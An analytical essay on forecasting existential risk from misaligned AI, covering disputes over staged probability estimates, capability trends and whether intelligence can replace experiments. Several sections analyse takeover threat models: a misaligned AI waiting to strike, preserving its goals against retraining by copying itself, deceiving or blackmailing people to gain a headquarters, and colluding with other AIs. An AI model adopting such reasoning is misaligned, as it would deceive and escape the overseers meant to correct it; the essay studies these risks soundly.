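In Carlsmith's breakdown, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares objected that one could instead list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. These might be that it has at least 20 years to prepare, that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and that researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but used them to show that giving each step a moderate-sounding probability produces optimism or pessimism depending on which outcome one splits into steps.

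Carlsmith replied that the three conditions are not all strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This is a good reply to that list, but both sides have to check whether each of their steps is required. Carlsmith's six premises are mostly required. For example, a permanent loss of human power almost has to involve enormous damage along the way. Carlsmith also thought that routes outside his premises added little risk.

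Carlsmith considers whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also suggests that it may be better to ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Defeating one hostile AI would make premise 5 false for that system, but someone could build another the following year.

Splitting up a forecast still has advantages. The blogger Jeff Kaufman used a staged model to estimate whether cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky cited the model as another example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended the approach. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up before he built the model, so he was hardly adding stages to justify his doubts. He also argued that listing the stages makes people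 think through what has to happen and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about plans. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith made the complementary point that refusing to split a claim up can hide how many things it requires.

### The dispute after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same quarrel resumed when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply. The estimate rests on five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the failure of those before it:

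- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training, using human feedback, is enough to align them (70 percent).
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70 percent).
- Frightening near-misses lead people to shut the systems down (60 percent).
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog gives the AI an 80 percent chance of success if events get that far, and so already accepts most of premise 1 of the argument about vastly superhuman AI. Making the AI's success at that point certain would raise the total only to 3.2 percent. If it were also certain that nobody would shut the AI down in time, the total would be 8.1 percent. Most of the optimism in this estimate comes from the belief that developers will manage to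 align their systems, which is a technical matter.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because every number was explicitly conditional. In Silver's case, passing the early stages made the later ones very likely, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still fail to kill everyone. Harms replied that it is easier to state a condition than to imagine it. For example, Bentham's Bulldog lists reinforcement learning as a reason for hope at the third stage, although the second stage has already assumed that this kind of training failed, so the same evidence lowers the risk twice.

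Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages, each with a 70 percent chance of success, into one with a 91 percent chance. This would leave the total unchanged, since the chance that both stages fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But merging them is a useful check on the original numbers, because someone who finds 70 percent modest for each stage may hesitate to assign 91 percent to the two combined.

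The criticism of the last stage is also about conditioning. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the AI might need experiments it could not run secretly, or that no cheap weapon could kill everyone. Harms replies that by this stage the AI has already avoided being stopped, so it could run experiments openly, with money, allies and access to laboratories. This is a fair point about secrecy, but it does less to show that a suitable weapon exists, since people's failure to stop an AI is only weak evidence about what physics and biology allow.

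Harms then applied the method he was criticizing to the idea that near-misses would save humanity. For that to happen, he argued, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, act together, win, and maintain a ban afterward. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is about one in three instead of 60 percent, which would raise Bentham's Bulldog's total to a little over 4 percent. But these steps are linked too, since governments frightened enough to cooperate and shut a system down would probably be more willing than usual to keep the ban.

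Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate danger. Harms imagines someone who considers each year of the coming century separately and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these estimates imply a 63 percent chance of doom over the century, even though the forecaster has no specific knowledge about a year such as 2093. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same problem in arguments that list many ways for something to happen. In the earlier example of an AI with ten independent routes to its goal, overestimating each route's chance as 25 percent instead of 10 raises the AI's estimated overall chance of success from 65 to 94 percent.

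Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether people build superintelligence and, if they do, whether things turn out fine. This avoids lowering the estimate by adding stages, but it combines alignment, human resistance and the AI's physical means into a single probability, so a forecaster using it could not say how much the estimate would change if the AI were certain to win.

### A chain with no weapons step

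Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four survival stories are a technical plateau (the science fails), a cultural plateau (a ban), alignment and oversight. They similarly leave out weapons, logistics and how people might survive an attack. Cappelen and colleagues explicitly set aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether with military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic pressure or something else.

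Their definitions make this possible. An "extremely powerful" system is one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so it has the means of destruction by definition. Someone who thinks that killing or permanently subduing billions of people is physically very difficult can still use the framework, but has to express this by giving the technical plateau a higher probability. This moves the difficulty to the start of the chain, where it looks like a question about computer science.

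Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters to show how the estimate varies. The last column below adds a new calculation of what each forecaster would conclude if oversight always failed, as the argument about vastly superhuman AI implies.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) if oversight always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
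| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 36% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Removing the hope of oversight adds at most about 14 percentage points to an estimate. It raises the strong optimist's estimate tenfold, but only to one in a thousand, because the other three layers are so reliable.

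Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 percent chance. They put this pessimist's probability of doom at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be 32 percent, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. They themselves conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". If there is even a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful systems appear, keeping the risk below 5 percent requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds.

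The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is 1 in 2^4, so it is the kind of number Soares distrusts. The estimate would be sound if someone had real reasons to put each layer at 50 percent after the earlier ones had failed. If they chose 50 percent out of uncertainty, the estimate reflects the number of layers more than any facts about AI.

### Averaging over the size of the lead

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by making the likely common cause explicit. If a large capability lead would make several of the later steps easy at once, then the size of the lead should appear in the calculation. For a misaligned AI that acts against people, the chance of takeover is

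P(takeover | misaligned) = Σ P(lead) × P(takeover | lead)

where the sum runs over the possible sizes of the lead. The table uses invented numbers to compare two forecasters who agree completely about how an AI with a given lead would fare and disagree only about how large the lead will be.

| Lead | Chance that the AI wins | First forecaster's probability of this lead | Second forecaster's probability of this lead |
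|---|---|---|---|
| Vast | 0.99 | 30% | 80% |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 50% | 15% |
| Slight | 0.05 | 20% | 5% |
| **Chance of takeover** | | **0.51** | **0.85** |

Both forecasters accept the weak reading of the argument, that a vastly superhuman AI would almost certainly win. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 1 would add less than one percentage point to either total. The estimate is still uncertain under the argument, because it depends on how large the AI's lead would be.

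The table also shows when it is useful to know about the non-technical steps. Suppose nobody knows whether an AI with a moderate lead would win 10 percent of the time or 80 percent, because that depends on how well armies, health services and companies respond. The chance of takeover could then be anywhere from 36 to 71 percent for the first forecaster, and from 81 to 91 percent for the second. The strong reading, that such knowledge adds nothing, is therefore roughly right for the second forecaster but badly wrong for the first.

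The same success rates can reproduce the dispute over Carlsmith's fifth premise. With probabilities of 20, 45 and 35 percent for vast, moderate and slight leads, the formula gives Carlsmith's estimate of 40 percent. With 94, 5 and 1 percent, it gives Soares's estimate of 95 percent. So the two could agree on the success rate for each size of lead and still disagree this much about the outcome, because they assign different probabilities to each lead.

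Judging by their exchange, the lead is only part of the explanation, and Carlsmith and Soares probably also disagree about the success rates in the formula. Carlsmith asked how Soares's pessimism would change if capabilities grew more slowly, or if a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world were harder to get. He also found takeover much harder to imagine without advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology, especially if the AI's ability to hack were also limited. Soares thought the case for an AI gaining such an advantage through thinking alone was close to settled.

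## Would AI be vastly superhuman when it first acted against people?

An AI might be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith's estimate easily allows for such systems. Soares thinks the gap in ability between the two is narrow, so an AI that could do that much damage could probably kill everyone too. If he is right, most hostile AIs would be vastly more capable than people by the time they acted. Otherwise, people might face AIs they could beat.

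### The narrow band

In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives two reasons to think AI would be vastly superhuman when it first acted against people. He expects AI capabilities to rise quickly, and he thinks a small improvement in the quality of thinking can make a large difference to what it achieves. There might be tasks for which a million hours of work by six-year-olds is useless but a million hours by 14-year-olds is enough. If researchers had spent all their time getting an AI from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey, it might then take only a weekend to become capable enough to be useful. Similarly, he argues that a designer of microscopic machines who could do only 90 percent of the reasoning would not get machines with 90 percent of the intended effect.

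Carlsmith doubted that this holds for technology in general. Flying differs sharply from not flying, but the first airplanes, in 1903, covered only hundreds of feet, and planes took years to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He also argued that someone who could almost build microscopic machines could probably do other impressive things. Soares agreed, but said those things would not let them save 90 percent of the world. Carlsmith found the comparison with children more convincing, and accepted that there might be a large gap in quality between one AI model and another ten times its size.

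A sharp threshold in one technology makes the band narrow only if killing everyone and doing a trillion dollars of damage both depend on that technology, and they may not. An AI that was far from designing new machines might still crash a financial system, so the gap between those two abilities could be wide even if each arrived suddenly.

Carlsmith also rejected the idea that developers would release an AI at a single moment and hope for the best. He expected companies to spend years working with systems already capable of seeking power, trying them in limited settings and withdrawing them when problems appeared. Soares thought that only a huge effort at worldwide coordination could give companies that much time, and that civilization was incapable of such an effort.

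### Passing human scientists

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rob Bensinger makes a broader case that AI would suddenly take a lead over people. He discusses AI that has the basic mental machinery to reason as well as people do in all the hard sciences, and expects it to outperform human scientists immediately or very soon after developers first build it.

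Bensinger argues that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that they can barely multiply two long numbers in their heads. Engineers can design an AI specifically for science, and can give it more hardware when they want it to think more. In about a year, AI went from being unable to win a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest. Bensinger thinks any one of several advantages would be enough for AI to overtake human scientists. Humanity would have time to adapt only if AI reached roughly the human level and then stayed there.

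Human ability covers a narrow range of possible abilities, but AI might stay near it for a while because developers train these systems largely on records of human work. Better-than-human work is harder to learn because nobody has produced examples of it yet. Go is an exception because a program can learn by playing itself millions of times, and every game has a clear winner.

Bensinger turns this expectation into a premise he calls "high early capabilities": unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale up early science-capable systems until those systems understand their situation and can kill everyone if they want to. One critic had objected that arguments of this kind treat the success of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Bensinger does state it, but combines it with a prediction that developers will keep scaling,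 which depends on companies and governments. Someone could easily accept that prediction and reject the claim that the resulting system could defeat humanity, which is the first premise of the argument about vastly superhuman AI.

"Early" here means within about five years of the point at which a developer could build such a system in a year. That leaves room for a long period of dangerous but beatable AI, so the first hostile system might not have a vast lead even if the full premise is true. But Bensinger points out that Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress, did not expect much time between human-level science and superintelligence either. Christiano expected the gradual progress to come earlier, in the decades between GPT-4 and AI that could match human scientists.

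### Uneven abilities

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, predicts a messy period of years, if not decades, in which AI is modestly better than people at almost all economically important tasks. Its remarks about what AI cannot yet do in software are out of date, but its model of skill is still useful. A weak programmer might plan a project with twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. On large projects, these effects multiply over many layers of planning. An AI can therefore go from incompetent to highly competent at a given task within one generation of models, but it masters tasks one after another because they differ in difficulty.

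On this view, Soares is right that single tasks have sharp thresholds, but there is no single threshold for everything. If a takeover requires an AI to be good at hacking, persuasion, manufacturing and war all at once, the AI has to wait for the skill that develops slowest, and by then it will be far beyond people at the others. If one skill is enough, uneven progress lets the AI act sooner, when it may still be quite ordinary at everything else.

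AI may be very slow to learn some skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that for most tasks it has nothing to practice on. The internet contains an enormous amount of computer code, but its material on winning elections or negotiating with armed groups is mostly commentary. Reed compares learning such skills from text to training a chess engine on chess commentary instead of games.

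Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve this. AI researchers working inside a data center could tell whether a new model scored better on their test of politics, but not whether it had become better at politics. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Some of the necessary information does not exist until people make choices in a real market or election. Reed expects a superintelligence that improved itself in isolation to do about as well in the real world as he does at Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game in which the elaborate strategies he prepares collapse within minutes.

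An AI that learned quickly enough would not need to prepare, because it could learn politics or war as it went along. Reed replies that its designers could not develop such a learning method without testing it on varied real problems. This reply seems to be the weakest part of his case. Bensinger's central observation is that human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never tested anyone on it. But human astronomers still needed telescopes and centuries of practice, so the example does not show that fast learners can do without experience.

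If Reed is right, AI will become broadly superhuman only after companies have put it to work across the economy. This would give people more warning, but AI would already hold a great many positions of responsibility by then.

### What the trend lines measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest task that the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

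The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, which made the prediction look much too low, though the plausible range for that model was 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

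The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI's own work on AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted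 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares said that once AI contributes significantly to AI progress, the world is already in the "endgame", which might last three months or three years. By that standard the endgame has begun, and its length matters a good deal to whether hostile systems would appear while their lead was still small.

We can't tell from any of these measurements how far ahead AI is in a conflict. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not show the likelihood of a takeover. A software task usually stays the same while the AI works on it, and a computer can check the answer. In war and politics, opponents react to each move, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right. Logistics depends on ships,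 roads and factories, which don't work faster just because the planner thinks faster.

Reliability also matters more in a secret campaign than in a programming test. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the AI cannot retry any of them without revealing itself. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the success rate that METR's main chart uses, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step, the plan works 11 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, it works 90 percent of the time. An AI that could test its steps privately would do better.

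AI results are less impressive where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too, and the newest models' test designs rate as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

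Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside those companies. Extending the trends gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. This was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam acknowledges some objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which publishes less data, may be far ahead. The gap is too large to ignore, and it appears in computing work, where AI should be at its best.

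The trends can still help assess Soares's narrow band. Suppose that the ability to do harm doubled every 3.6 months, like the time horizon, and that killing everyone required k times as much ability as doing a trillion dollars of damage. AI would then take 3.6 × log₂(k) months to cross the band, which is under four months if k is 2, about a year if k is 10, and about two years if k is 100. It would cross in a weekend only if the two thresholds were within about 1.3 percent of each other. Soares could answer that harmful ability jumps instead of growing smoothly, but then the measured trends are no evidence for his view.

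### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Sable, the AI that defeats humanity in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, Claude did more of the work toward the end, and a computer checked every step.

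Neither Claude nor its owner, Anthropic, has decisive power, so mathematical skill on this level does not automatically bring it. Anthropic still has competitors with models of similar strength and remains subject to governments and courts. The proof appeared on the same day as METR's results on judgment, and together they suggest that AI can reach the top of mathematics while remaining mediocre at other intellectual work. Reed's account would predict this, since mathematics is a written subject in which a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

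The comparison is much less informative about whether a system this capable could take over the world if it tried. Sable sets out to gain power, but there is no sign that Claude has attempted anything similar, so the fact that Claude has not taken over doesn't show that an attempt would fail. A misaligned system with the same abilities might use them very differently. The proof also isn't much evidence about stronger systems that companies have not released.

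It does bear on a prediction from 2021, when Soares described good automated theorem proving as "a hair's breadth away" from full artificial general intelligence and said he would expect to see certain kinds of theorem proving just before the end. He did not say which kinds, so the prediction is hard to score. If the Riemann hypothesis counts, either general superintelligence is very close or mathematics was a weaker sign of it than Soares thought. Carlsmith replied that AI might automate mental work bit by bit instead of all at once, which so far fits the uneven results better.

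### When a patient AI would act

Even if AI improves gradually, a weak AI with hostile goals might wait until it was strong before acting against humans. Cold Takes compares this to people who want to overthrow a government, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and behave themselves until they see a chance to act together. In the meantime, a company that found its AI useful would run more copies of it and give it more responsibility. The first serious attempt might then come from a system with a vast lead over humans.

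Waiting is risky for the AI, however. Developers may discover its goals, change them by further training, or replace it with a successor that wants something else. Let p be its chance of winning now, q its chance if it waits a year, and s the chance that its goals survive the year without anyone discovering them. If winning is all it cares about, it should wait only when

s × q > p

For example, suppose a year's delay would raise the AI's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent. It should then wait if s, the chance that its goals survive the year, is above one in three. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, it would release about five new models in the year, and the AI's goals would need roughly an 80 percent chance of surviving each change of model for waiting to be worthwhile.

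Whether an AI system's goals survive in its successor depends largely on how developers train the successor. If they use the same methods and data, the successor may have much the same goals, which would give the older system little reason to act soon. The older system might also preserve its goals by helping to design the successor or by keeping a copy of itself elsewhere. But a system that expects its developers to correct its goals in the next version may have a strong reason to act even when its chances of success are poor.

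A system that gets some of what it wants by cooperating has more to lose from a failed attack. It might wait longer than the formula suggests, or never attack at all. Others may misjudge their chances and act too soon. With many systems in use, the first attempt is likely to come from one of the least patient. If 20 hostile systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of acting early, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent. An early failure would not stop a stronger system from trying later, but people would have some experience by then.

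### Rivals of similar strength

An AI that waits before acting becomes more capable, but everyone else gets better AI in the meantime. One commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, wrote that a rogue agent's chance of taking control depends mostly on how capable it is relative to other agents. The capability lead is also relative, since it is measured against humanity together with the AI systems on its side. An AI could therefore be far more capable than any system of 2026 and still have a small lead.

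No public model is currently far ahead of the others. About a week after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. These scores do not cover unreleased models, and the first company to automate its research might get far ahead of its competitors.

Rival AIs protect people only if they are on people's side. Bensinger argues that AIs with no interest in human survival would have no reason to stop one of them from killing everyone, and some reason to help it remove potential competitors. Cold Takes likewise expects the balance of power to fail if AIs cooperate against humans, because humans would then face their combined strength. Since companies train their models in similar ways, a flaw that made one system hostile might affect the others too. The size of the lead would then depend on how many systems shared the flaw, which is partly a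 technical matter.

### An army of human-level minds

If AIs did cooperate, they might not need to be cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument on Cold Takes, starting from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just trained a human-level system can therefore use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies. Suppose that training took 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so running one copy for a year takes about 3 × 10²¹ calculations. The computing power used for training would be enough for

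10³⁰ / (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies

each running for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a forecast that such AI would arrive around 2036, is several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the same hardware, so their numbers might reach billions.

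These AIs would begin on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky thinks they would need a "headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and factories. They might persuade or blackmail people into buying property for them, deceive the company whose servers they used, or make a deal with a government. Once they had weapons and allies, other governments might hesitate to attack them, as governments already hesitate to attack many small countries.

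This is a serious argument that AI could defeat humanity without a vast lead, but it depends heavily on non-technical steps. Someone has to sell the land, move the money and overlook the electricity use, and a government has to decide whether to attack while it still can. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate and want to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. If half of them stayed loyal, hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would be helping to defend humanity.

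### Disempowerment without an attack

Humanity could lose control even if no AI ever acted against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments depend on taxes from their citizens' labor. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, economies, states and cultures would all need people less.

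Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Voters could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Each step could be legal and profitable, and every AI could be doing what its owner asked.

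Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

The first outcome seems much easier to reach than the second. People who no longer worked could still own shares or receive a public income, and they would become unable to afford food only if the AI economy grew very large or became very unresponsive to their needs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that nobody has seen a society that did not need its people, so past experience of governments and markets may be a poor guide to how such a society would treat them.

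This route requires only that AI be better or cheaper than people at most work, which is far less than being vastly superhuman. It also involves no battle, so the claim that a superior mind would be certain to win one doesn't apply. Forecasting it means predicting how voters, owners and governments will respond to the loss of work.

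## How far can intelligence replace experiments, materials and time?

Even an AI that thought far better than any person would need machines, materials and information to defeat humanity. It may get them soon after working out what to do if good thinking is the scarcest input, but if experiments, factories or ships are scarcer, a vast lead in mental ability might bring only a modest lead in power.

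### Thinking as the bottleneck

Soares holds the first view. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he writes that the bottleneck on a decisive strategic advantage is very likely deep, high-quality thinking. For example, he thinks that only a lack of such thinking is very likely holding back nanotechnology, meaning machines with molecular precision.

One reason is that living cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and Soares expects that a mind with sufficient mastery of protein folding could put them to very general use. He also points out that anyone with an internet connection can obtain money anonymously and pay strangers to do physical work, including work in laboratories. Finally, he thinks that a better understanding of physics brings new capabilities. People learned how to light every home with electricity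 and how to release energy from atoms, and trees and viruses are proof that molecular engineering can achieve at least what they do.

Soares adds that people who wanted to use AI to end the danger would need a precise action that left the world in good shape, whereas an AI indifferent to humanity could choose from a much wider range of cruder, destructive actions. Such actions would presumably need less testing, since their side effects wouldn't matter to the AI.

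Carlsmith found takeover hard to imagine without advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology. He asked how much of the pessimism about AI would remain if human-level AI were still far from being able to build such technology with little more than its mind and ordinary tools. But he conceded that methods nobody has thought of yet might be the largest category of danger. Soares answered with a list he considered easily sufficient: unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds, and unknown tricks of physics.

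Soares's examples from physics support him only in part. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and within months many understood that a bomb might be possible. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, after an enormous industrial effort to produce the material for it. Insight was necessary, but it was a small part of the work. An AI that hires people faces a similar limit, because they still work at human speed and can make mistakes, ask questions or call the police.

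Critics of Soares's view cite at least four limits: some things are unpredictable, some data do not exist yet, some skills exist only in people's habits, and building and moving things takes time. Greater intelligence helps with some of these more than others.

### Unpredictability

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting conditions is off by δ, the error after a time t is about δ × e^(λt), where λ describes how fast the system magnifies errors. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

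T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, much better measurement extends it only a little. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however good or bad the original forecast was.

Weather simulations are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Suppose errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day) and current measurements start with an error 1/32 of the tolerance. The formula then gives a horizon of ten days, and better instruments would extend it as follows.

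| Improvement in measurement | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| 1,000 times | 30 days |
| 1 million times | 50 days |
| 1 billion times | 70 days |

Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require the starting error to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerance, which is far below the random jostling of air molecules. A cleverer forecaster would need the same precision, because the formula already assumes a perfect understanding of the atmosphere. The table also understates the difficulty, since errors in small gusts grow faster than errors in large storms.

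But an AI might not need to predict an outcome to achieve it. A good pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be after 20 bounces, but keeps it near the flippers, where small corrections work. A captain who doesn't know next month's weather can sail a sturdy ship and change course when a storm appears. The prediction horizon in the formula starts again with each new observation, so an agent that can observe and adjust every day rarely needs to predict a year ahead.

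This is a good reply for an AI that can act openly, but a weaker one for an AI with a secret plan, because corrections require sensors and helpers in the right places, and each correction is another chance for someone to notice. The AI's opponents can also watch and adjust, and they can make themselves harder to predict, for example by sending out patrols at random times.

Human affairs may also be hard for anyone to predict. In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that no forecaster could avoid because the events are partly random. They believe people are already close to this limit in many of these tasks, and they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections than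 trained people, especially teams using simple software.

A small calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose a candidate has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A perfect forecaster says 60 percent and receives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², which is 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent receives 0.25, only 0.01 more.

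But whether an error is irreducible depends on what information the forecaster has. An AI that could read millions of private messages might no longer see the same election as a 60 percent chance, and one that could influence voters would have less need to predict their behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is therefore most convincing when people and AI have the same evidence and neither can affect the result. Greater intelligence cannot remove true unpredictability, but it can make a plan less dependent on it.

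### Missing data

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring what AI can do, goes further. In posts that Noahpinion reproduces, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since further improvements barely matter once the ratio is near its limit. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

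On this account, even a perfect intelligence needs something to convert. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, writes that a better reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". For example, suppose an engineer knows nothing about how a new device works and wants to be 95 percent sure that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. However intelligent the engineer is, this takes about 300 trials without a failure, because a device that failed exactly 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time.

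Suppose one of a million possible designs for a device works. Trying them one at a time would take about half a million attempts on average. A brilliant engineer would usually know something about how the device works and would choose better tests. If each test could rule out half of the remaining designs, 20 tests would be enough. Intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the need for experiments without removing it, since even ideal yes-or-no tests can't reliably find the working design in fewer than 20.

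Smith objects to Chollet's claim that people with tools can nearly match AI. He suspects that the world contains what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another but not chaotic. Language may be an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then large language models learned to use it fluently. If biology or politics follows similar laws, AI could get much more out of existing data than human teams can. Nobody knows how common such laws are, so neither Smith nor Chollet has shown how far AI could surpass human science.

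Protein design is one current measure of how far reasoning can go before an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a 19 percent success rate, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate.

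Even if only 11 percent of designs bind, a single round of testing will probably find one that does. If every design had the same independent chance, at least one of 20 would bind 90 percent of the time, and at least one of 40 would do so 99 percent of the time. A laboratory can test 40 designs side by side, so the extra attempts use more materials but take hardly any more time.

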